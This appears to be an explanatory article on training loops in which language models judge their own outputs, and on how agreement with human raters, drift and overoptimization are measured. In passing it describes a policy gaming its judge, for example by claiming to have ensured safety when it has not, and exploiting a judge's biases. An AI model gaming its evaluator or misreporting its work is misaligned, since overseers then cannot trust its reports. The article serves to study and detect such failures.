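# Do AI models that judge their own training data keep agreeing with human raters?

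## The training loop, its judge and how agreement with people is measured

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of better and worse answers, which a person or a machine has to rate. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the reward model scores the LLM's answers during training. In a newer practice, called LLM-as-a-judge, an LLM rates the answers directly. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term broadly as using LLMs to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against rules, criteria or preferences set in advance.

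The judge is an LLM that scores or compares the outputs of the policy, the model being trained. Sometimes the judge and policy are the same model, or two models from the same family, and the judge's scores determine what the policy learns from next. Repeated training of this kind is a self-judging loop. The loop is attractive because it needs few human ratings. However, the judge's standard for a good or safe answer may diverge from that of human raters, and each later round of training would then build on the error.

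*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of LLM evaluation and safety, describes the wider problem as a gap between a proxy and its target, where a score can improve while the quality it stands for remains uncertain. It adds that using models to evaluate models can increase this uncertainty when the evaluations are not anchored to human ratings or task results.

### One round, and the next

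*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop in detail. The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written prompts and answers. They also taught it to grade, using 1,630 examples drawn from the Open Assistant dataset. That dataset held human rankings of answers but no written gradings, so an early version of the model wrote the gradings and the researchers kept those whose order matched the human ranking. Human opinion entered the judge through this step, and the model trained on no new human ratings afterward.

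A round then runs as follows.

1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
3. The same model reads each answer together with a grading instruction and returns a score out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades every answer three times, and the average counts.
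4. The best-scoring and the worst-scoring answer form a pair. If their scores are equal, the pair drops out.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, makes the better-scored answer more probable relative to the other one.

The first pass produced 3,964 pairs. The updated model then wrote and graded new answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for the next update.

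Grading four answers three times each for those 10,906 pairs takes about 131,000 judgments, not counting the pairs that dropped out. No panel of people could supply that many cheaply. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the price of GPT-6, an OpenAI model, at about $12 per 1,000 judgments in its low reasoning setting, so 131,000 would cost under $1,600.

Other loops use different verdict formats and selection rules. Gu and colleagues list four formats for a verdict, which are a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, and a pick from several options. A loop can also select answers by a pass mark, training the policy on every answer above a certain score. The selection rule determines which of the judge's mistakes do harm. Best-against-worst pairing uses only the order of the scores within one prompt, so a judge that adds a point to every answer's score produces the same pairs, as long as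 the scale has room at the top. Under a pass mark, the extra point lets worse answers into the training data.

### Which model does the judging

In the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, the policy (the model being trained) also judges its own answers. One set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) does both jobs, so every update that changes how the model answers can also change how it grades. They chose this design because, they argued, a reward model learned from people and then frozen limits how far the policy can improve, and a judge that improves along with the policy might remove that limit. But sharing weights also leaves the loop without a fixed point of comparison, so nothing inside it reveals when the grading gets worse.

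A frozen judge keeps the comparison fixed. The developer saves a copy of the model as the judge, holds its weights and grading instructions constant, and lets only the policy change. If only the weights are frozen, the judge can still drift, because the same weights can return different verdicts under new instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a system called EvoLM in which the judge stays frozen while its written criteria change during training, from wording as loose as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a particular fact, such as an expected answer of 144.

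A developer may instead pick a judge from the same model family, such as a larger model from the same company. Self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, may then extend to other models in its family, a bias called family preference. Models can also be related through their training data. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using scenarios that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had written. They checked whether a judge favoured models from its own family, using a control judge for comparison, and separately whether it favoured models trained on data from its own family.

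A judge unrelated to the model being trained can still share some of its habits. DeShong and colleagues point out that LLM judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, for example because they share a bias. Training with an unrelated judge is not part of the self-judging loop, but is the natural comparison for it.

### Why agreement can change

Judge drift is a change over time in a judge's agreement with people. It can happen even when the judge stays the same, because agreement also depends on the outputs being judged and the people rating them.

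A judge that shares weights with the model being trained changes by design, while a commercial model used through an online service can change without the developer's knowledge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. Average severity changed in all five pairs, in one case by 133 points on a scale of 1,000, which shows how much scoring can differ between two models that look interchangeable. One of the older models became unavailable halfway through the study. Sunkavalli cautions that each comparison mixes the model with the software that serves it. For that reason, and because these were commercial upgrades, the sizes of the changes do not carry over to rounds of self-training.

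Training changes the outputs in every loop, so a frozen judge keeps scoring answers unlike those it was checked on. Shan and Shao distinguish an ordinary shift from gaming. In an ordinary shift, a criterion such as factual accuracy changes meaning once most answers are correct and only subtle errors remain. In gaming, the policy learns to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety when it has not.

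The raters and their guidelines also change. Sunkavalli recounts that research on human essay marking has documented shifts in markers' standards for decades. Guidelines often change for good reasons. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take, two of the researchers reviewed the judge's outputs in three main rounds, and their rubric changed several times during the process. A plot of agreement across those rounds would have combined the effects of improvements to the judge and changes to the rubric.

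To separate the causes, a developer can vary one at a time and hold the other two fixed. To isolate the effect of the judge, the developer can run each round's judge on the same human reference set, a collection of human-rated items kept out of training. To isolate the effect of the outputs, the developer can run the original judge on each round's new outputs and have people rate them too. To check the raters, the developer can mix old items into the new batch and see whether people still rate them as before. If the developer has only one agreement figure per round, measured with that round's outputs, judge and raters, they cannot tell which cause explains a change.

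### Agreement, kappa and rare unsafe items

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It is easy to understand but can be inflated. If people call 95% of answers safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

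Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

An invented example shows how kappa changes when a training loop makes unsafe answers rare. In round 1, people rate 1,000 outputs and find 100 unsafe. The judge flags 80 of those and 20 safe ones. It agrees with people on 960 outputs, so raw agreement is 96%. People and the judge each flag 10% of outputs, so by chance they would both say "unsafe" on 1% and both say "safe" on 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78.

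By round 3, only 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. The judge flags 8 of them, along with 8 safe ones. Raw agreement has risen to 98%, but chance agreement has also risen, to 96.5%, because the judge and the human raters now label almost every output safe. Kappa drops to 0.43, and the share of unsafe outputs the judge flags has halved from 80% to 40%.

The judge did get worse at catching unsafe answers, but roughly two thirds of the fall in kappa comes from the rarity of those answers. If the judge had kept its round 1 error rates, catching 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagging 2.2% of safe ones, it would have flagged 16 of the 20 unsafe items and about 22 safe ones, and kappa would still have dropped to 0.54. Raw agreement is misleading in the other direction. A judge with the round 1 error rates would have scored 97.4%, slightly below the actual judge, which missed more than half of the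 unsafe items but raised fewer false alarms.

Cicchetti and Feinstein documented the pattern of high agreement with low kappa in 1990, and researchers who validate judges handle it in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to chance-corrected figures because safety labels are often heavily skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports two alternatives alongside raw agreement. One is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two labels equals twice the raw agreement minus one. The other is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates.

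In the example, PABAK rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and AC1 from 0.95 to 0.98 while the judge's catch rate halves, so neither alternative would have revealed the decline. Both statistics avoid the effect of rarity by giving little weight to errors on the rare label, which is the important one in safety work. The choice of statistic hardly matters when labels are more balanced. In *AgentAbstain*, where about a third of responses had the rarer label, three human raters reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.87 and an AC1 of 0.90.

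*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for averaging the share of unsafe items the judge catches and the share of safe items it passes, which gives both labels equal weight. Here, this average stays at 0.89 when only the mix of items changes and falls to 0.70 when the judge gets worse, as it should.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 3 with round 1 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
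| Unsafe items flagged | 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Safe items flagged | 20 | 8 | about 22 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Share of unsafe items caught | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Reporting the two component rates separately is better still. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates, which it calls sensitivity and specificity, from a set of items that both people and the judge have rated. The rate at which a judge flags items is generally a biased estimate of the true rate. In round 1 of the example, the judge and people each flag 100 items, but only because the judge's 20 misses happen to equal its 20 false alarms.

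*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot that resembles the invented case. A judge model labelled 54 outputs for safety risk and matched the human label on 72.2% of them. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have matched 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the judge caught none of the 11 outputs with a risk label. The judge was also one of the three models under test, so a third of the outputs were its own. One person wrote the test items and supplied all the human labels. The pilot illustrates the arithmetic, but it has too few items to support conclusions about judges in general.

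Some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa may not be due to chance agreement alone. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human comparisons of the answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge, but the raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie. The best judge's raw agreement was 84.9%, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 if two labels were used equally often. The reported kappa was 0.51, so part of the gap probably comes from the ties rather than from chance agreement.

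An average over several safety criteria can also hide poor agreement on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

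### Ranks and signed error

Many judges give scores instead of labels, and their agreement with people is usually summarized as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the human scores fit a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order. Spearman's version correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of items that the judge and people put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Yuan and colleagues used both rank correlations, along with pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs the judge puts in the human order. They compared answers to the same prompt, which suits the loop because it also compares answers within a prompt. A correlation across many different prompts can be high merely because some questions are easy for the policy and others hard.

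Correlation coefficients don't show whether a judge is too generous. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, points out that a judge whose scores differ from human graders' by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when that amount is large. It therefore also reports the average size of the deviations and kappa on the pass or fail decision. Sunkavalli's essay judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores on a Portuguese essay set, but the harshest and mildest judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

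Signed error is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so a positive value means that the judge is more generous than people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open-weight judges score 300 answers from GPT-2, an old and weak model, on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with the human average, LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23.0 points higher and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges rating how relevant documents are to a search query also overrated far more often than they underrated.

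For pass or fail verdicts, the corresponding failure is over-approval, which means passing outputs that people would reject. The overall signed error, which is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate, can hide this. In the worked example, the signed error is zero in round 1 and 0.4 percentage points in round 3, but the share of human-rejected items that the judge passes rises from 20% to 60%.

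A judge is calibrated, in the broad sense, if its scores match the ratings people would give. A judge can be calibrated on average and still score particular kinds of answer too high or too low, so signed error is most useful when developers break it down by topic and by human score. When a pass mark decides which answers are kept, a judge that overrates only the worst answers does more damage than one that overrates only the best.

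### Confidence and abstention

Calibration can also mean, more narrowly, that a judge's confidence matches how often it agrees with people. If a judge is 90% confident in each of a thousand verdicts, about 900 should match the human ones.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured a judge's confidence in three ways: by asking the model to state it, by running the judge ten times and counting how often the winning verdict came up, and by reading off the probability the model assigned to its answer word. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower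 scores are better for both measures.

Suppose a judge is 90% confident on 600 items and agrees with people on 75% of them, and is 60% confident on another 400 and agrees with people on 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Its Brier score is 0.222, and would fall to about 0.209 if it stated 75% confidence instead of 90% on the first group. The two scores measure different things. If the judge stated 69%, its overall rate of agreement, on every item, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help find the doubtful verdicts.

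Tian and colleagues tested 14 models and found that most were overconfident. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the correct answer in 49.7% of cases, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 39 percentage points when it stated its own confidence. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, was correct in 77.4% of cases, with an ECE of 12 points. The test set, JudgeBench, has objectively correct answers, so these figures measure how well confidence matches correctness and only indirectly reflect agreement with people. Newer models may do better.

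In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested how well a judge model's confidence matched its rate of agreement with human preferences. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on about 72% of chat comparisons, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual agreement) was 0.22. They reduced the error to 0.095 by showing the judge examples of several individual annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and averaging the resulting probabilities.

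A judge with good confidence estimates can abstain, returning a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passing the item on. Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict. Jung and colleagues set the threshold with 500 human-labelled items, starting very high and lowering it as long as a statistical upper bound on the disagreement rate stays below the chosen limit. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, a chain of three judges, from cheap to expensive, covered 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* applies a similar rule, sending a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger LLM.

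Abstention works in a training loop only under two conditions. First, new items must resemble the labelled ones for the guarantee to hold. Each round of training makes them less similar, so the threshold has to be reset with fresh human labels. Second, the judge must be less confident when it is wrong. In the search task of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the judge was almost as confident in mistaken approvals as in correct ones, and sometimes more so. With such a judge, a threshold would discard correct verdicts about as often as wrong ones.

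### People as the yardstick

People disagree among themselves, so a judge should be tested on whether it agrees with a person about as well as another person would. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.80 between human raters and tested how far each judge's kappa was from that average, relative to the spread among people. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.78 to 0.82. DeShong and colleagues propose a similar rule for their coaching model, to keep a judge if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other, but they have not yet recruited the experts. Such a rule is easier to pass with a small sample, because differences are harder to detect. A judge's correlation with the average of nine raters also should not be compared with the correlation between two individuals, because the average is steadier than any one rater.

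Agreement among human raters varies widely between studies. Tiwari's nine raters correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so rater noise explains almost none of the judges' low correlations with them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges rate legal analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the people reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several raters, of only 0.09. The judges reached 0.41 among themselves and correlated between 0.16 and 0.33 with the human average. An average of three ratings that barely agree is mostly noise, and by a standard reliability formula no judge could expect to correlate with it much above 0.5, so these low correlations don't by themselves show that the judges failed.

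Agreement among human raters can also change from one round of the loop to the next. As the policy improves, the differences between its answers get smaller and raters disagree about them more often. The judge's agreement with people may then fall even if the judge has not got worse, and only repeatedly measuring agreement among the raters would show that this was the cause.

Measuring a judge's consistency with itself is no substitute for measuring its agreement with people. Tiwari's two judges, run three times on each answer, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers. Their correlations with the human average were 0.28 and 0.34 respectively, so the more repeatable judge agreed less with people. Norman and colleagues explain how such results come about. A judge that always picks the answer shown first is perfectly repeatable but ignores quality. Two of their 21 judges,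 Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on repeatability despite a marked bias towards one position. Swapping the answers exposes this bias because it produces presentation flips, which are verdicts that change with the order of display.

Some judges aren't even consistent from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench and found an alpha between runs of 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. Settings explain some of the contrast with Norman and colleagues, who switched off random sampling. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time with sampling off, but as little as 70% of the time with it on.

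Averaging several runs, as Yuan and colleagues do in their loop, reduces this noise but leaves any consistent bias in place. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made essay judges more stable but no more accurate.

### Following agreement across rounds

For a judge that may change during training, Shan and Shao propose a drift measure. It uses a frozen, varied set of prompts and responses, which the judge scores before training and again at round t:

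drift = 1 − corr(score at round t, score at round 0)

The correlation can be Spearman's. The measure is 0 if the judge still orders the items as it did at the start, and larger if the order has changed. A drop in the correlation beyond a limit set in advance would trigger new criteria or a human audit. Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

The measure detects changes in a judge's scores, not errors. Drift is high if a judge starts out poor and comes to agree with people, but zero if it was wrong at round 0 and stays wrong in the same way. Because the measure is based on a correlation, it also misses a uniform rise in scores. A frozen judge will score the frozen items as before, apart from random noise, so drift stays near zero even while the policy learns to exploit the judge. The noise needs a baseline, since an unstable judge's scores won't correlate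 perfectly with those it gave an hour earlier. Human ratings of the reference items, which Shan and Shao suggest as an anchor, would show whether the judge has moved towards people or away from them.

How many ratings this takes depends on the design. Suppose a developer rates a separate random sample of outputs in each round and wants to notice a fall in agreement from 80% to 75%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of items per round is

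(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

which comes to about 1,100. A fall of ten points, from 80% to 70%, needs about 300.

Rare labels require more human ratings. In round 3 of the worked example, the judge caught 8 of 20 unsafe items, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. Detecting the example's halving of the catch rate takes about 23 unsafe items per round, or about 1,150 rated outputs when 2% are unsafe. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 300 unsafe items per round, or nearly 15,000 randomly sampled outputs at the same prevalence. Raters can review fewer outputs if the developer oversamples those likely to be unsafe and weights them back to their true share in the analysis.

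Scoring the same items every time requires far fewer of them, because the differences between items cancel out. If a changed judge turns right verdicts into wrong ones on 7.5% of a fixed set and wrong into right on 2.5%, detecting the same five-point fall takes about 310 items. The reduction can be greater for numerical scores. Sunkavalli found that a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts in severity between model versions, and that the smallest needed about 100. Such a set can show whether a judge has become harsher or milder on old material, but checking whether the judge still agrees with people about the policy's current outputs requires new human ratings of those outputs every round, in the larger numbers that fresh samples need.

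## Theory: how repeated filtering can change a judge's agreement with people

An invented example shows how a frozen judge can make more mistakes from one round to the next as the outputs change.

In a hypothetical example, people approve 50% of outputs in any style. The judge approves 60% of outputs in one style, S, and 40% of outputs in every other style. Within each style, the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's. Style S might be a confident tone, or the policy's own way of writing if the judge has a self-preference bias. Style S starts at 20% of outputs, and each round trains the policy to reproduce the mix of styles among the outputs the judge approved.

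Of the 100 outputs in the first round, the judge accepts 12 in style S (60% of 20) and 32 in other styles (40% of 80). Style S therefore makes up 12 of the 44 accepted outputs, or 27%, and the next round starts from that share.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in style S | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% | 65% |
| Judge's average approval | 44% | 45% | 47% | 49% | 51% | 53% |
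| Human approval | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Signed error, in points | −6.0 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +3.1 |

People still approve only half of the outputs, so a developer who took the nine-point rise in the judge's approval rate as a sign of improvement would be mistaken. Over-approval has grown, since the judge now passes 53% of the outputs that people reject, up from 44%. Raw agreement does not reveal this because verdicts unrelated to the human ones match them half the time whatever the mix of styles, which keeps agreement at 50% in every round. Signed error is also misleading because it is closest to zero after three rounds, when the judge's excess approval of S almost cancels its shortfall on everything else. Only a breakdown by style shows that the judge's approval rate is consistently ten points too high for S and ten points too low for everything else.

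### Retraining on selected outputs

The example is a special case of a general result. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a selector picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The selector is more likely to pick a candidate with a higher reward r. If K is very large, one round changes the probability of each output x as follows:

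new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

In the style example, the judge's approval rate corresponds to e^r. The odds of style S grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each round, so S would reach 94% after ten rounds and eventually displace all other styles.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. The average therefore rises faster when outputs differ more in reward, and stops rising when they all have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could produce. They also showed that, for large K, running t rounds is equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the initial model has weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round.

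The proof assumes that the selector's preferences never change, the reward has an upper limit, the initial model already produces some top-reward outputs, and training reproduces the selected outputs perfectly. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the predicted direction of change is more reliable than the predicted speed. The selectors in the paper are people, such as users choosing one of four generated images, which is why the title refers to human preferences. If an AI judge selects the outputs instead, the same proof implies that training optimizes for the judge's preferences, including its errors.

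Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model came to produce airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the class shares became increasingly uneven over the rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge with no explicit preference for a style could favour one in the same indirect way.

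Mixing real data into every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward still ends up above its starting level. They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per prompt. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter. In the style example, the share of S settles at 29% instead of heading for 100% if half of each round's training data keeps the original mix, and at 50% if only a quarter does.

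Real data constrains the outputs but leaves the judge's bias in place. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering with a verifier helps at first by removing noise, but that the model later converges on the knowledge encoded in the verifier, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. Small amounts of real data may also fail to protect a model from deliberately bad selections, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in image experiments.

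People's preferences can change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users whose tastes shift each round towards the average of the model's outputs. With no outside reference data, any output with a large enough initial advantage comes to dominate, and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. In the first case, agreement between a judge and its raters could rise because the raters had adapted to the outputs. The paper models human users, but a shared-weight judge that trains on its own outputs might adapt similarly.

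### When the judge's score and the true score part

In the style example, true quality stays constant. Quality can also rise and then fall while the judge's scores keep rising, a pattern called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's choices, then optimized a policy against the small models and checked the result with the large one.

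They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Two formulas fitted the gold score. For picking the best of n answers, it was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Under the first formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The small model's score kept rising past the peak, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

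Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons a judge's scores can diverge from true quality, two of which would affect agreement differently. The first is noise. If a judge's score equals true quality plus an independent error, selecting high scores also favors outputs whose errors raised their scores. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a two-point gain in the judge's score brings an expected one-point gain in quality. As selected scores rise, the judge overrates the outputs by a growing margin, but they still get better. The second cause is unfamiliar outputs. A judge that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to the second cause.

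Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, and more training comparisons generally helped. Penalizing movement away from the initial policy acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance from that policy. The curves describe small reward models checked against a larger "gold" model. They leave out any mismatch between the gold model and human intentions, an omission that Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of the work.

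*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the truth. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trains in this way, so it can also be overoptimized.

Repeating the process can help if each round brings new information. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a reward model retrained on fresh human feedback each time, would add βd log k to the final true reward. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances from each round add together. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over the rounds and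 that improvements levelled off after about three. Neither result applies directly to a self-judging loop, where the judge changes between rounds without new human labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a ceiling on what a given amount of human feedback can achieve. In their model, true quality varies between responses with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about it only from M pairwise comparisons. If the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, then

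gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The ceiling has two parts because a policy can only pick out good responses if it is allowed to move towards them and the comparisons contain information about them. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by only 37%.

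Aouad and colleagues tested the data part over that range, training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest model, log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

More rounds of self-judging increase K without adding human comparisons, which suggests that gains should run out. But this ceiling applies only to gains from the human comparisons, because the theorem assumes a policy that starts with no information about quality. An LLM has already been trained on a lot of human writing, including criticism, so a self-judging loop could use that knowledge to improve beyond the ceiling.

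A changing policy does not always make its judge less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that the average reward its judge gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during training.

### The 2026 guarantees for self-rewarding training

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) presents theorems that seem to offer stronger reassurance, which it describes as the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding language models. In the procedure it analyses, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and the reward for each is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. Unlike the loop of Yuan and colleagues, this procedure has no grading instruction and no score for helpfulness or safety.

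The main theorem concerns the model's favourite answer, the one it considers most probable. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where

- n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds;
- κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the initial model gives its favourite answer, so it is large for an unsure model;
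- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round;
- γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the favourite and the runner-up.

With enough samples, the model becomes confident in the answers it rates highest, and the effect of low initial confidence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the ideal result of each update.

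The bound doesn't depend on human ratings or correct answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. If training puts equal weight on reward and on staying close to the old policy, the best update squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The model converges as the theorem describes, but on the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their later stage isn't fitted to one either, because the reward is still the model's own probability.

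The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Because c covers the initial model as well as later ones, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term in the brackets cannot exceed the first. Taken literally, this means additional rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also loose for long answers. A model that assigns 90% probability to each word in a 100-word answer assigns the whole answer a probability of about 0.00003. With c that small, the bound stays above 100% until n passes roughly 38,000, even with γ and δ set to 1.

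A theory that connects confidence with quality must also assume that a model's most probable answers are better. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), which analyses the same kind of reward, says it is unclear in advance whether this is true and relies on the success of earlier experiments to support it. The assumption may hold for arithmetic but fail for a contested safety question. In one experiment on moral arguments, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that self-rewarded training made a model more decisive without improving its judgment.

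### Why agreement could improve

The case for self-judging rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A person who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap:

gap = average true quality of the outputs after the judge's filter − average true quality before it

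If 60% of a policy's answers are correct and 66% of the answers that pass the filter are correct, the gap is 6 points. In the style example the gap is zero, because human approval stays at 50% after the judge's selection. A positive gap requires the judge to favour better answers on the whole, but it doesn't require high agreement with human raters. The gap also doesn't count the good answers that the judge rejects. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a related definition, which compares the accuracy of one answer with that of an answer picked from several, for instance by majority vote.

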